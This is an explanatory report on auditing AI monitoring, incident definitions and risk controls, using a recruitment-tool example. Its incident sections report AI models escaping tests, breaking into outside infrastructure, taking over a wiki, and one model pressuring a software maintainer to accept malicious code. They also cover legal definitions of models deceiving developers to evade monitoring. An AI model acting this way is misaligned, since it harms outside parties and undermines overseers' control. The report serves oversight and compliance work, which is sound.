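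Checking more often doesn't help by itself, because each sample is too small to show much. If the employer split its 500 decisions into four weekly checks of 125 and set the alarm at 3 errors a week, it would have a false alarm in about 6% of normal months and would catch a doubling of the error rate within the month only 28% of the time. The remedy is to add up the results as they come in. Factories have done this with running totals called CUSUM charts since the statistician E. S. Page proposed them in 1954.

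All this assumes that the recruiters who check the decisions make no mistakes. If they wrongly marked 1% of the 500 decisions as errors, they would report about 5 errors that didn't exist on top of the 2 real ones, and the alarm would go off in more than four out of five normal months. A second recruiter should therefore read the CV behind every decision that the first marks as an error, preferably without seeing the tool's score or the first recruiter's opinion.

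"Continuous" monitoring means little, then, without a sample size, an interval and an alarm level. It also needs a stated coverage: METR's October 2026 review of OpenAI's monitoring of its own AI agents found that some activity fell outside it. An auditor could check a clause such as this one:

> Each month the employer shall draw 500 of the current version's decisions at random. Two recruiters shall judge them within ten working days. If both judge the same 5 or more rejections to be wrong, the employer shall check 2,000 further decisions within a month and record the result.

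The follow-up sample keeps the cost down because the employer pays for the larger check only in months with an alarm. It would still miss most doublings in their first month, but both sides would know this when they signed the contract.

### What NIST heard from practitioners

NIST's AI centre asked practitioners in 2025 how they monitor deployed systems and what obstacles they face. The agency calls AI monitoring "a vast and fragmented space" in its announcement, *New Report*. Rao and colleagues started with 23 papers and drafted a set of categories from them. They also gave the papers' abstracts to three commercial language models, asked for categories, and revised the combined results themselves.

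The centre then held three online workshops in April and May 2025, one with 33 federal staff, one with 26 invited outside experts, and one with 157 members of the NIST AI Consortium. These counts add up to 216, but Rao and colleagues give total attendance as over 250. At the Consortium workshop, attendees drew up their own categories before they saw NIST's draft, which reduced the risk that they would just agree with it. Two reviewers sorted the workshop statements by theme. The team sorted excerpts from the literature in the same way. Its collection had grown to 87 papers by the cut-off in June 2025.

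The result was six categories of monitoring. The examples on the right apply them to the recruitment tool.

| Category | Question | What the employer or vendor might measure |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Does the system still work as intended? | Wrong rejections among the decisions checked |
| Operational | Does its infrastructure give a consistent service? | Hours of downtime, and CVs that fail to load |
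| Human factors | Is it transparent to people, and is its output good? | How often recruiters overrule a score |
| Security | Is it secure against attack and misuse? | CVs containing hidden instructions to the model |
| Compliance | Does it follow laws, standards and policies? | Whether the required logs exist |
| Large-scale impacts | Does it promote human flourishing? | Whether people with career gaps do worse at all fifty customers |

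The categories overlap, as Rao and colleagues acknowledge. The ratio of women's to men's pass rates, for example, could belong to functionality, compliance or large-scale impacts. Large-scale impacts are also much harder to audit than the other categories, because there is no agreed measure of flourishing and attendees were still asking how to define "impact". The six categories are still useful as headings for a monitoring plan. An employer that checks only errors and downtime, for instance, would see that it has nothing under human factors.

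Workshop attendees talked about human factors more than the papers did, while the papers gave more space to security. Neither said much about operations or compliance. Rao and colleagues think the difference on human factors could mean that researchers have neglected the subject. It may, but the counts record what people chose to mention, not how often each kind of monitoring fails in practice, and many attendees were academics who had come to discuss open problems. The workshops also took place in spring 2025, before most of the agent systems that firms now use existed.

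Five groups of problems affect all six categories. Practitioners lack trusted methods, especially standards for what to measure and how, and they have trouble inspecting systems that other companies built. Vendors release new versions faster than people can adapt their checks. Competition discourages spending on oversight, and qualified staff and computing power are expensive. On incentives, one attendee said that a developer has no reason to build monitoring features unless customers will pay for them.

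Attendees also raised the "streetlight effect", the habit of searching where the light is good instead of where the lost object is likely to be. An employer has this problem if it tracks pass rates because the tool reports them for free, but never pays anyone to look for errors. A vendor has it too if it tracks server speed in detail but neglects problems that are harder to measure.

The gaps in functionality monitoring affect the alarm calculation most directly. Practitioners said they lacked baselines, thresholds for acting on a change, and reliable data on the right answers. To set its alarm at 5 errors, the employer had to know that 2 was normal, and it could learn that only by paying recruiters to judge CVs. One attendee added that it was often unclear what to do after finding an anomaly.

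NIST grouped the questions that remained open by who, what, when, why and how:

- Who should monitor a system, who should fix what they find, and how can they avoid putting the burden on users?
- What should they measure, and should that depend on the risk or on the particular use?
- When should they measure it? One attendee asked, "Does continuous really mean continuous?"
- Why monitor at all, when firms already have risk management and audits, and how does monitoring differ from an audit?
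- How should they combine automatic checks with human judgement, and which tests from before release still work afterwards?

Some of these questions are less open than they look. A firm can work out a sensible interval between checks once it has decided how large a change it needs to catch, how quickly, and how many false alarms it can tolerate. Monitoring and auditing are also fairly easy to tell apart in principle. Monitoring means measuring the tool, while auditing means comparing evidence, including the monitoring records, with requirements. But no one can calculate who should do the work or who should pay.

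Rao and colleagues conclude that "common terminology is nascent", as are best practices and validated methods. Their publication contains no requirements, so no firm can conform to it or breach it. It is useful to an auditor as evidence that a promise to "monitor the system in line with best practice", without further detail, had no settled meaning in 2026.

### What EU law would have the firms record

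The AI Act gives monitoring duties to both providers and deployers. Under Article 12, a high-risk system must be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. Providers and deployers must each keep the logs under their control for at least six months. Article 26 requires the deployer to monitor the system according to the provider's instructions and to inform the provider where relevant.

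The draft European logging standard, prEN 18229-1, fills in some of the detail. In CEN's *AI trustworthiness framework*, as the draft is called, an event is any change of state or circumstances, including an expected change that doesn't happen. If the vendor's tool is supposed to send borderline CVs to a recruiter, a CV that never arrives is an event too. The provider has to log events for several purposes:

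- to analyse hazardous situations, meaning those that expose people to a source of harm;
- to spot possible "substantial modifications", which are changes the provider didn't plan for when it assessed conformity and which affect the system's compliance or intended purpose;
- to support its own post-market monitoring;
- to help deployers monitor the system.

The provider decides which events serve these purposes and has to keep reviewing the choice. For the recruitment tool, a sensible list would include every score, the cut-off at the time, the model version, each file the tool couldn't read and each time a recruiter overruled a score. It would also include updates from the model's developer, because an update might amount to a substantial modification.

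Under the draft's definition of traceability, an authority or the provider should be able to reconstruct from the logs how the system was functioning, well enough to verify that it was the version on the market and was operating within its intended purpose. An auditor could test this by picking one applicant whom the tool rejected in March and asking for the tool's version, the applicant's score and the cut-off. People could still disagree about what counts as "well enough", but missing records would be obvious.

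Even complete logs wouldn't show whether the rejection was right. CEN lists changes in prediction accuracy among the events a system might log, but the tool can't detect such a change unless someone gives it recruiters' judgements or some other record of the right answers.

If any identified hazardous situation could cause irreversible harm, the draft also requires the provider to keep logs at least until that harm can be identified and traced to its cause. A lost job opportunity is arguably irreversible, since the employer has given the job to someone else. An applicant might not learn for a year that software had rejected her, and the Act's six-month minimum would then be too short.

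ISO/IEC 24970 is an international standard for AI system logging. It describes common logging capabilities and an information model, a shared structure for the logs' contents, for use with a risk management system. The European draft, prEN 18229-1, makes it a normative reference, so some or all of its content counts as part of the European requirements. A vendor would therefore need both documents, plus the European drafts on risk and quality management that prEN 18229-1 also cites. The draft went out for public comment on 28 May 2026, and its catalogue entry gives 30 May 2027 as the publication date, six months before the vendor's duties begin.

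Logs are only one input to post-market monitoring. Article 72 requires the provider of a high-risk system to actively and systematically collect, document and analyse data on the system's performance throughout its lifetime, to evaluate whether it still complies. The recruitment vendor therefore can't just wait for complaints. The monitoring must be proportionate to the technology and its risks, and must follow a written plan.

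The original Act required the Commission to adopt a template for the plan. In November 2025 the Commission proposed to stop prescribing a harmonised plan, a change the Council of the EU described as offering more flexibility. This would help a vendor whose product doesn't fit the template. It would also remove the most obvious way to compare two vendors' plans, since one could promise to check 5,000 decisions a month and the other to "review customer feedback regularly".

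Digital Policy Alert lists the post-market monitoring duties as in force since 2 August 2026. They probably have no practical effect on the recruitment vendor until its other high-risk duties begin in December 2027.

### What the employer sees and the vendor doesn't

The employer chooses the cut-off score and knows whom it hired, how they performed, which applicants complained and whether recruiters follow the scores. The vendor may see none of this. If recruiters began rejecting everyone below the 90th percentile to save time, the vendor's logs might still show normal scores even though many more good applicants were being rejected.

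The vendor can compare scores across its customers. If scores fall at all fifty employers in the same week, the cause is almost certainly the tool or its underlying model, but if they fall at only one, the applicants there have probably changed. An employer that sees only its own figures can't tell which of these has happened without a re-test.

Only the language model's developer can be sure when the model changed. According to the literature that Rao and colleagues reviewed, developers, hosts and providers each hold only part of the information, and promises of confidentiality to business customers can stop them from sharing it. A contract can fix much of this. The vendor could agree to announce every model update in advance, and the employer could agree to send the vendor the results of its monthly check as totals without names.

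### How banks monitor their models

US banks have had supervisory guidance on monitoring models since 2011, when the Federal Reserve issued the letter SR 11-7. Many AI documents still cite that letter, but on 17 April 2026 the three main bank regulators replaced it with the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), or SR 26-2. A contract that requires monitoring "in accordance with SR 11-7" now refers to withdrawn guidance.

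The new version defines ongoing model monitoring as evaluating how closely a model's performance matches expectations when products, clients, data or market conditions may have changed. A related activity, outcomes analysis, compares the model's outputs with what happened. If the results stay outside the bank's own performance thresholds, the bank may need to adjust or rebuild the model. The same applies to models a bank buys, even if the vendor won't reveal the code.

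This is close to what the employer needs. It compares real outcomes with an expectation set beforehand, and it requires the buyer not to leave everything to the vendor. Banks also have an advantage because a loan is either repaid or not, so they eventually learn whether they were right about the people they accepted. Like employers, they rarely learn how the people they turned down would have done.

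However, the guidance would not work as audit criteria. The Federal Reserve states that it contains no enforceable standards and that supervisors won't criticise a bank for not following it, although they may act on violations of law or unsafe practices that result from poor model risk management. The guidance defines model risk as possible adverse *financial* consequences, so a bank could monitor a model perfectly without counting the applicants it harmed. It is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It also excludes generative AI and AI agents because they are new and changing fast, so the best-known text on model monitoring wouldn't cover a bank's use of the recruitment tool, which contains a language model.

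When the April guidance came out, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, said in *Model Risk Management* (2026) that the regulators would soon ask for information about banks' use of AI. On 4 November the OCC, acting alone, announced a framework in *Super Intelligence* (2026) to help its examiners evaluate how banks use AI. The framework applies mainly to the generative and agentic systems that the April guidance leaves out (OCC, 2026).

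Performance monitoring is one of the framework's sixteen components. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's summary, *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), banks may adjust their metrics, thresholds and escalation procedures to suit a system's possible consequences, its autonomy and how fast it changes. They may also monitor average performance and rare events that could cause serious harm. Sampling works poorly for rare events. A fault that affects one decision in 100,000 would turn up in a monthly sample of 500 about once in 17 years, so a bank that worries about such faults needs automatic checks on every decision. The framework sets no enforceable standards either, and gives no numbers.

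### Objections from privacy and cost

A firm has to keep data about people to monitor how its system treats them. Workshop attendees asked NIST how to review system logs without invading privacy, and some of the papers warned that timestamps and details of activity can identify a person even without a name. The problem is acute in recruitment, because CVs contain a lot of personal information and an employer needs to know applicants' ethnicity to compare error rates between ethnic groups. EU data protection law treats ethnicity as especially sensitive. Monitoring also affects recruiters' privacy, since the logs record which scores each recruiter overruled.

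Much of the monitoring needs less data than the objection implies. The employer can track pass rates by keeping monthly totals and deleting the rest. Recruiters checking for errors need 500 CVs for a few weeks, with names and photographs removed. The logging draft has a clause on privacy and log protection, and defines de-identification, the process of removing the link between a record and the person it describes.

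That reply answers only part of the objection, because anyone who knows an applicant's former employers could recognise her from a CV without a name. Deleting records early can also hurt the people it is meant to protect, because an applicant who suspects discrimination needs evidence of how the tool scored her. A reasonable compromise is to keep the score, version and cut-off under restricted access for as long as she could bring a claim, and to delete the sampled CVs after the monthly check.

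Attendees told NIST that thorough monitoring was expensive, especially when people had to take part, and that firms might avoid it because of the cost. For the employer in the example, checking 500 decisions costs £625 a month, or 2.5% of the £25,000 in recruiters' time that the tool saves. Checking 5,000 costs a quarter of the saving. That is a lot, but the tool would still save the employer far more than the checks cost, and the employer could reserve the larger sample for the months after a model update.

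Another AI model could judge the CVs for much less money, but its judgments would first have to match those of experienced recruiters on a sample. It should be a different model from the one inside the tool, which would probably rate its own mistakes as correct.

Small employers have a stronger case against being required to run their own statistical monitoring, which would cost them money and provide almost no useful information. A firm with 200 applicants a month can expect 0.8 wrong rejections in a normal month and 1.6 if the error rate doubles. Even if it reread every CV, which would defeat the purpose of buying the tool, it couldn't reliably tell the two rates apart.

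The vendor can solve this by pooling its customers' checks. If fifty employers each checked 100 random decisions a month, at £125 apiece, the vendor would have the sample of 5,000 that catches a doubling across all employers 98% of the time. The pooled sample would still miss a fault confined to one customer, and an employer with unusual applicants would need its own checks. Pooling also works only if all fifty employers define a wrong rejection the same way. If some count only applicants they would have hired, and others count anyone they would have interviewed, the vendor can't interpret the total.

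## What counts as an AI incident

The main definitions of an AI "incident" differ on whether harm must have occurred, how serious it must be and which kinds of AI count. For example, if an employer's monthly check finds that its recruitment tool wrongly rejects too many applicants, the definition determines whether that fault is an incident and whether the employer has to report it.

### The OECD's incident and hazard

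The broadest definitions are in the OECD's *Defining AI incidents and related terms* (2024). An AI incident is an event, a circumstance or a series of events in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads, directly or indirectly, to at least one of these harms:

- injury or harm to the health of a person or group;
- disruption of the management and operation of critical infrastructure;
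- violations of human rights, or breaches of laws that protect fundamental, labour or intellectual property rights;
- harm to property, communities or the environment.

An AI hazard is an event or circumstance that could plausibly lead to an incident. In safety standards, "hazard" refers instead to the source of harm itself.

The OECD sets no minimum severity for an incident, so a warehouse robot injuring one worker counts even if the injury is only a bruise, as does a robot killing ten. Its definition of a hazard is even broader, because the harm only has to be plausible. Almost any AI system that makes decisions about people could plausibly breach someone's rights, so nearly every recruitment tool would count as a hazard.

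Experts and government officials deliberated over this wording for more than 18 months, according to *Name it to tame it*, an article on the OECD's AI site. Two of the experts came from the Digital Safety Research Institute and drew on their work on the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports. The OECD lets each government choose which incidents and hazards to cover, and it does not require anyone to report them.

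### The EU's serious incident

Article 3(49) of the EU AI Act defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that leads, directly or indirectly, to one of four outcomes:

- a person's death, or serious harm to a person's health;
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- infringement of obligations under EU law that protect fundamental rights;
- serious harm to property or the environment.

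The third outcome doesn't include the word "serious", so on a literal reading a single unlawful rejection of an applicant counts, while property damage counts only if it is serious.

According to the law firm DLA Piper (2025), many of the definition's terms are vague or undefined, and industry has widely criticised them. The Commission's draft guidance, published in September 2025, lists misclassifications and significant drops in accuracy among its examples of a possible incident or malfunction, according to Hunton's *European Commission Opens Consultation on EU AI Act Serious Incident Guidance*. A wrong rejection by the recruitment tool is a misclassification, so it easily meets the first half of the definition. Whether it meets the second half depends, again, on a legal judgement about fundamental rights.

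Article 73 requires the provider of a high-risk system to report a serious incident to a national authority once it has established a causal link, or a reasonable likelihood of one, between the system and the incident. The report is due at most 15 days after the provider or deployer learns of the incident. The limit is 10 days for a death and two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure or a "widespread infringement". Springlex's *Article 73 Reporting of serious incidents* explains a widespread infringement as an unlawful act that harms, or is likely to harm, people's collective interests. The infringement must also reach across borders, so a recruitment vendor with customers in several EU countries could face the two-day limit. An employer that identifies a serious incident must immediately tell the vendor, and then the authority. Recruitment vendors probably have until December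 2027 to comply, as with their other high-risk duties.

Article 55 separately requires developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to report serious incidents to the Commission's AI Office "without undue delay". *AI Act incident notification* points out that Article 55 applies to models, but Article 3(49) defines a serious incident as something that happens to an AI system.

In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped from an internal cybersecurity test and broke into part of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Bastians and Herbosch (2026) argue in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that OpenAI had to report this incident in the EU, but that future incidents may fall outside the Act's reporting duty.

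OpenAI also reported that its agents had taken over a dormant German wiki. Hennis (2026), in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*, doubts that this met the definition, since nobody died, critical infrastructure kept running and no published account pointed to a breach of fundamental rights. Hennis's firm sells AI compliance training, but the reasoning follows the Act's wording. If a company with OpenAI's legal resources reports an event that may not qualify, a small vendor will probably struggle to tell which events do.

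### California's and New York's critical safety incident

Two US states cover only the largest models, those whose developers used more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations to train them. State of California's *California SB 53* (2025) lists four kinds of "critical safety incident":

1. Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves), or changes or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury.
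2. A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
3. A developer or user loses control of a model, causing death or bodily injury.
4. A model deceives its developer in order to get around the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. This doesn't count if it happens in a test designed to elicit such behaviour.

A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute, in a single incident, to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or to more than $1 billion of property damage. The model must also contribute in one of a few listed ways, such as by giving expert-level help with a biological weapon. Only the fourth kind of incident can occur without harming anyone.

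The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, whose final version the governor signed in March 2026, copies this list. California gives a developer 15 days from discovering an incident to tell the state's Office of Emergency Services. From 1 January 2027, New York State Senate's *Section 1422 Reporting* (2026) gives a developer 72 hours to tell a new office in the Department of Financial Services. The 72 hours start when the developer determines that an incident has occurred or learns enough to reasonably believe that one has, whichever comes first. In both states, if lives are in imminent danger, the developer has 24 hours to alert the police or another suitable authority.

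When the reporting period starts can matter more than how many hours it lasts. Suppose a developer finds records on 1 March that justify a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred, and confirms the incident on 20 March. Its New York deadline is 4 March. Its California deadline is 4 April if "discovering" an incident under that state's law means confirming it, which is the interpretation in Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025).

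An auditor can check a deadline against dated emails and logs, though "reasonable belief" is open to dispute. The number of deaths is also easy to check. "Materially increased catastrophic risk" is much harder to check because there is no agreed way to measure catastrophic risk.

### The control incident, and the guidance of October 2026

*Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response*, by the US agencies NIST, NSA and CISA, defines an "SI control incident" as an occurrence in which one or more AI agents take significant uninstructed actions that compromise the operator's policies, controls or security measures. The definition doesn't depend on harm. The policies, controls or measures must be meant to define the agent's task or ensure human oversight, and they can be explicit or implicit. An action is "uninstructed" if neither the operator nor an attacker directed it, so an agent that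 obeys instructions a criminal has hidden in a web page doesn't meet the definition.

The AI system is the source of a control incident, whereas an ordinary cybersecurity incident targets a computer system or its information. A control incident need not involve hacking. For example, an AI agent making unauthorised payments would qualify.

The guidance divides a firm's work into five stages:

- **Prepare:** limit what agents can reach, tell them what is out of bounds, and rehearse what staff will do if something goes wrong.
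- **Detect:** watch for unexpected activity, and check that the monitoring works.
- **Respond:** keep and analyse the evidence, and stop the agents.
- **Recover:** confirm that the agents are contained before restarting them.
- **Report:** coordinate with the people affected, notify the government and inform the public.

All of this is voluntary, so a firm can report nothing without breaking a rule. The definition would also be difficult to audit, because an auditor can't compare evidence with an unwritten, "implicit" policy, and two firms can set different thresholds for "significant". The agencies advise each firm to set its own criteria and severity scores, and they list severity scoring among the areas for future work.

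Parnes (2026), in *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, objects that the guidance leaves victims dangerously exposed. Parnes co-founded Mitiga, an incident response company, and would benefit if more potential victims prepared for such attacks. The guidance does address victims. One of its ten practices is to coordinate with affected parties, and it advises firms to set up a channel for outsiders' reports. But the criticism is fair for victims who can't tell whom to contact. A volunteer who maintains a piece of free software, for example, may not know that an AI agent sent a suspicious contribution, let alone which company's channel to use.

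### Who reports what, and when

| Term | Must harm have occurred? | Who reports | To whom | Time limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI incident (OECD) | Yes | Nobody has to | – | – |
| AI hazard (OECD) | No | Nobody has to | – | – |
| Serious incident, high-risk systems (EU) | Yes, including infringements of rights | Provider | National authority | 2, 10 or 15 days |
| Serious incident, models with systemic risk (EU) | Yes, if Article 3(49) applies | Model developer | AI Office | Without undue delay |
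| Critical safety incident (California) | Yes, except for deception of the developer | Developer of a frontier model | Office of Emergency Services | 15 days |
| Critical safety incident (New York) | Yes, except for deception of the developer | Developer of a frontier model | Office in the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours |
| SI control incident (US agencies) | No | Any firm that chooses to | Affected parties, government and the public | None that binds |

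### Two events under every definition

In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tested the hacking skills of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 model on a simulated network. The institute had left internet access on and the model's cyber safeguards off. In nine of 43 runs the model went beyond the test and acted on real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In the worst case it tried to get malicious code into a real software project and to pressure the maintainer into accepting it.

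AISI (2026) found that the model caused no real-world harm, but still called the event a serious incident. Anthropic wrote that the actions "impacted real people and organizations". The two accounts can both be true if some impact, such as the loss of an hour of a maintainer's time, does not count as harm.

In the second event, the recruitment tool wrongly rejects 80 people a month for six months, 480 in all, and nobody notices. Of these, 180 have career gaps, 180 have foreign qualifications that were misread and 120 have garbled CVs, the same proportions as before. The table does not cover where each law applies.

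| Definition | The UK test | The recruitment tool |
|---|---|---|
| AI incident (OECD) | No, if AISI is right that there was no harm | Yes, if any of the rejections broke equality or labour law |
| AI hazard (OECD) | Yes | Yes, from its first day in use |
| Serious incident (EU) | Probably not | Yes, if any of the rejections infringed fundamental rights |
| Critical safety incident (California and New York) | No | No |
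| SI control incident (US agencies) | Yes | No |

The UK test comes closest to meeting the fourth item in the states' definition, deception. The exception for tests probably wouldn't apply, because AISI was testing hacking skills and wasn't trying to elicit deception. But the model's deception was aimed at an outsider, and the states count only deception of the developer.

It does fit the agencies' definition. According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, the institute had not explicitly told the agents what they were not allowed to do on the internet. But the word "implicit" in the definition covers this case, because no one running a test on a simulated network intends the model to attack a real project.

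The recruitment tool doesn't meet the agencies' definition for the opposite reason. It scored CVs, as its operator instructed, but scored some of them badly. Under EU law, the 360 rejections for career gaps and foreign qualifications could be unlawful discrimination and therefore a serious incident, while the 120 for garbled CVs probably aren't.

The newest US guidance therefore counts the event with no reported harm as an incident, but not the event that harmed 480 people. This suits the agencies' aim of getting early warning of AI agents that escape control, before anyone is hurt. The EU's definition suits its lawmakers' aim of protecting people from harm by any AI system in a high-risk use, even one that follows its instructions.

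Every binding reporting deadline also starts when someone learns of the event or has reason to believe it happened. Nobody noticed the 480 rejections, so no deadline had started. A firm that monitors its tool poorly will therefore have fewer incidents to report than a careful one.

### Why incident totals are not rates

*The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the European Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic in November 2026 how many incidents they had had. The answer depends on what is counted as one incident, as well as on how "incident" is defined. The UK test could count as one incident or as nine, one for each run in which the model overstepped. The recruitment tool's failure could count as one incident, as three, one for each fault with a separate cause, or as 480, one for each wronged applicant. The total for both events could range from zero, under the state laws,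 to 489.

Public databases have their own criteria. The AI Incident Database accepts alleged harms and near harms implicating an AI system, so an entry doesn't require proof. The OECD's AI Incidents Monitor gathers cases automatically from news articles. Neither would contain the recruitment tool's failure, because no journalist could have written about it, but they may list a chatbot's insult to a celebrity within a day.

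Stanford University's AI Index reported that the AI Incident Database recorded 233 incidents in 2024, 56% more than in 2023. That could mean that AI did more harm, that more people used it, or that newspapers covered it more. Suppose AI tools caused 200 serious faults one year and the press found 5% of them, then 150 the next year and the press found 10%. The database would show a rise from 10 to 15 while the true number fell by a quarter. To calculate a rate, an analyst would also need to know how many systems were in use or how many decisions they made, and no database records that.

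The databases are still useful for learning what can go wrong. A vendor can search them for past failures of hiring tools and test its own product for the same faults. The vendor can't use them to show that hiring tools are safer than credit-scoring tools.

California will publish official, anonymised incident totals each year from 2027, and New York from 2028. These will be based on reports filed under state law instead of press coverage, but the legal definition of an incident is so narrow that a total of zero would be little evidence of safety. Because both states remove names, anyone who adds the two totals may also count the same event twice.

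### Should near misses count?

Aviation authorities use "incident" in almost the opposite sense to the OECD. Under the international rules on air accident investigation, an event in which someone dies or is seriously injured is an accident. An incident is a less serious event that "affects or could affect the safety of operation". Two aircraft that pass too close to each other have had an incident, even if no one is hurt.

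The airline industry learned from a crash why near misses should be reported. In December 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Washington's Dulles airport descended too early and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same approach in the same way and narrowly missed the mountain. United warned its own pilots, but TWA's crew never heard about the incident.

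In 1976 the US set up the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which lets pilots and others report near misses to NASA in confidence. NASA cannot punish them, and it removes names from the reports. The aviation regulator generally waives penalties for people who broke a rule by accident and reported it within ten days.

AI has parts of such a system. The US agencies define an "SI control near-miss" as an occurrence that didn't become a control incident but carried a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of becoming one. Hennis points out that the AI Act doesn't mention near misses, though the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose models mentions them three times. Under the Code, for example, a near miss can oblige a developer to reassess its safety framework. The Code also states that reporting a serious incident "is not an admission of wrongdoing". This assurance is weaker than aviation's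 waiver because it doesn't promise that the developer will avoid a fine.

The AI industry has good reasons not to copy aviation's near-miss reporting completely. A pilot who reports a near miss was on the aircraft and has a strong personal interest in avoiding the next one, while an engineer at an AI company usually risks only the company's reputation. An AI agent may also attempt hundreds of blocked actions in a day, and if each counts as a near miss, the few reports that matter will be hard to find. Publishing the counts would also make the firm with the best monitoring look the most dangerous, because it would detect the most near misses.

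These are reasons not to add near misses to the incident total or publish them by company, but they are weak reasons not to record them. A NIST workshop in May 2026 distinguished incident reporting, a formal notice to an authority, from information sharing, a continuing exchange among developers, researchers and governments. Near misses mostly belong in information sharing, where a firm can warn others without the warning counting against it.

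A firm can make its own definition precise enough to audit. The recruitment vendor could record a near miss whenever a new version fails a fixed test before release, for example because women's pass rate falls below four-fifths of men's. An auditor could then check the vendor's list of near misses against its test results and find any omissions.

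## Mitigation: controls and proof that they work

When a firm finds a fault in its AI system, through a failed test, a monthly check or a complaint, it has to decide how to respond. Standards call the measure it takes a control. An auditor can usually confirm quickly that a firm has a control, but needs much longer to confirm that it helps anyone.

### Controls, safeguards, treatment and risk control

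ISO/IEC 42001 defines a control as a measure that "maintains and/or modifies risk", wording adapted from ISO 31000. According to the notes to the definition, as reproduced by iTeh Standards, a control can be any process, policy, device or practice, and it may not always have the intended effect. A measure can therefore count as a control even if it has no effect, so a firm with more controls has not necessarily reduced its risks more than a firm with fewer.

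The standard uses "safeguard" without defining it. US federal security documents use the word as a synonym for "security control". Developers of frontier models mostly use it for barriers against misuse, such as a filter that blocks questions about making weapons.

"Risk treatment" and "risk control" differ more. Under ISO 31000, risk treatment means choosing and carrying out a response to a risk. The firm can give up the activity, make harm less likely or less serious, share the risk with an insurer, or knowingly keep it. In the medical device standard ISO 14971, risk control means choosing and carrying out measures that reduce risks to specified levels or keep them there. An employer that insures itself against the £16,000 a month it expects to pay in claims has treated its own risk but hasn't controlled the risk to applicants, because the recruitment tool still wrongly rejects 80 of them.

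### Three claims about one control

Suppose the employer adopts the second look at 2,000 CVs a month that score just below the cut-off. It could make any of three claims about this second look.

| Claim | Evidence | What could still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The control exists | A signed procedure that names who rereads which CVs | Nobody follows it |
| It operates as designed | Logs showing that recruiters opened all 2,000 CVs | They agree with the tool every time |
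| It lowers the risk | A test showing that they rescue applicants the tool wrongly rejected | The test CVs were easier than real ones |

If the logs show that recruiters spent nine seconds on a typical CV, the first two claims may be true, but the third is doubtful because the employer allotted three minutes.

The employer can test the third claim by planting CVs. It picks 100 past applications from people it later hired, changes the names, and mixes them into the pile as if the tool had scored them just below the cut-off. If the recruiters rescue 50, their rescue rate is 50%, with a 95% interval of about 40% to 60%. The planted CVs should include career gaps, foreign qualifications and bad formatting, because the tool gets those wrong.

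This result still doesn't show how many of the 80 people the second reading saves. It saves about 40 if all 80 score just below the cut-off, but only about 30 if 20 of them score much lower, because nobody rereads those 20 CVs.

Assessors of US federal computer systems already make a similar distinction. Under SP 800-53A, NIST's guide to assessing security controls, they assess how far a control is correctly implemented, operates as intended and produces the desired outcome. But that outcome is meeting security requirements, which does not necessarily prevent harm.

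### Risk treatment in ISO/IEC 42001

India has adopted ISO/IEC 42001 word for word, as the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Information Technology — Artificial Intelligence — Management System* (2024). According to iTeh Standards, CEN and CENELEC also approved it without modification on 13 March 2026. European adoption doesn't give it a presumption of conformity with the AI Act; JTC 21 wrote EN 18286 for the Act instead.

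Under clause 6.1.1, the firm sets criteria that separate acceptable risks from unacceptable ones. Clause 6.1.2 requires a risk assessment process that can give consistent, valid and comparable results when the firm repeats it. The firm identifies risks, assesses their possible consequences for itself, individuals and societies, estimates their likelihood where applicable, and compares the result with its criteria.

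Under Clause 6.1.3, the firm chooses its risk treatment options, works out which controls they need, and checks these against the reference list in Annex A to make sure it hasn't missed a necessary one. It then writes a Statement of Applicability and a treatment plan, and a designated manager approves the plan and accepts the residual risk.

Annex A contains 38 controls in nine groups:

| Group | Controls | What the employer might do |
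|---|---|---|
| Policies | 3 | Review its AI policy every year |
| Internal organisation | 2 | Give recruiters a confidential way to raise concerns |
| Resources | 5 | Record the data, software and skills the tool depends on |
| Impact assessment | 4 | Record how the tool could affect applicants |
| Life cycle | 9 | Set criteria for accepting a new version |
| Data | 5 | Record where its test CVs came from |
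| Information for interested parties | 4 | Let applicants report unfair results |
| Use | 3 | Keep to the uses the vendor intended |
| Third parties and customers | 3 | Agree with the vendor who checks what |

Of the 38 controls, 25 require the firm to document something, such as a policy, process or plan. A few go further, for example by requiring the firm to ensure that its data meet its own quality requirements. None of the 38 sets a numerical level of performance. The control on verification and validation requires the firm to define and document its measures and to specify criteria for using them. Guidance in Annex B suggests that these criteria could include acceptable error rates, but the firm chooses the rates.

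A firm checks its controls against the list in Annex A, but it may leave out listed controls or design its own. It records these choices in the Statement of Applicability, which contains every control the firm considers necessary, with a justification for each inclusion and exclusion. The employer could exclude the control on documenting a system's design, because the vendor designed the tool, and add the second reading as its own control.

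Manimbo and Sigman (2026), in *AI Governance and ISO 42001 FAQs*, expect most of the controls to apply to any organisation, though to different degrees. They work for Schellman, a certification body that sells the audits they describe. On their account, an employer would often share responsibility for a control with its vendor instead of excluding it. This reading is safer for applicants, because if the vendor and the employer each exclude a control as the other's responsibility, both statements will look complete and nobody will carry out the control.

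### What the auditor would see

Suppose the employer allows at most 40 wrong rejections a month, or 0.2% of applicants. The tool makes 80, so the risk is unacceptable, and the employer adopts the second reading. Annex B suggests human reviewers with the authority to override the system as one way to meet objectives for responsible use. An auditor could follow the control through these records:

1. The risk assessment, with 80 wrong rejections against a limit of 40.
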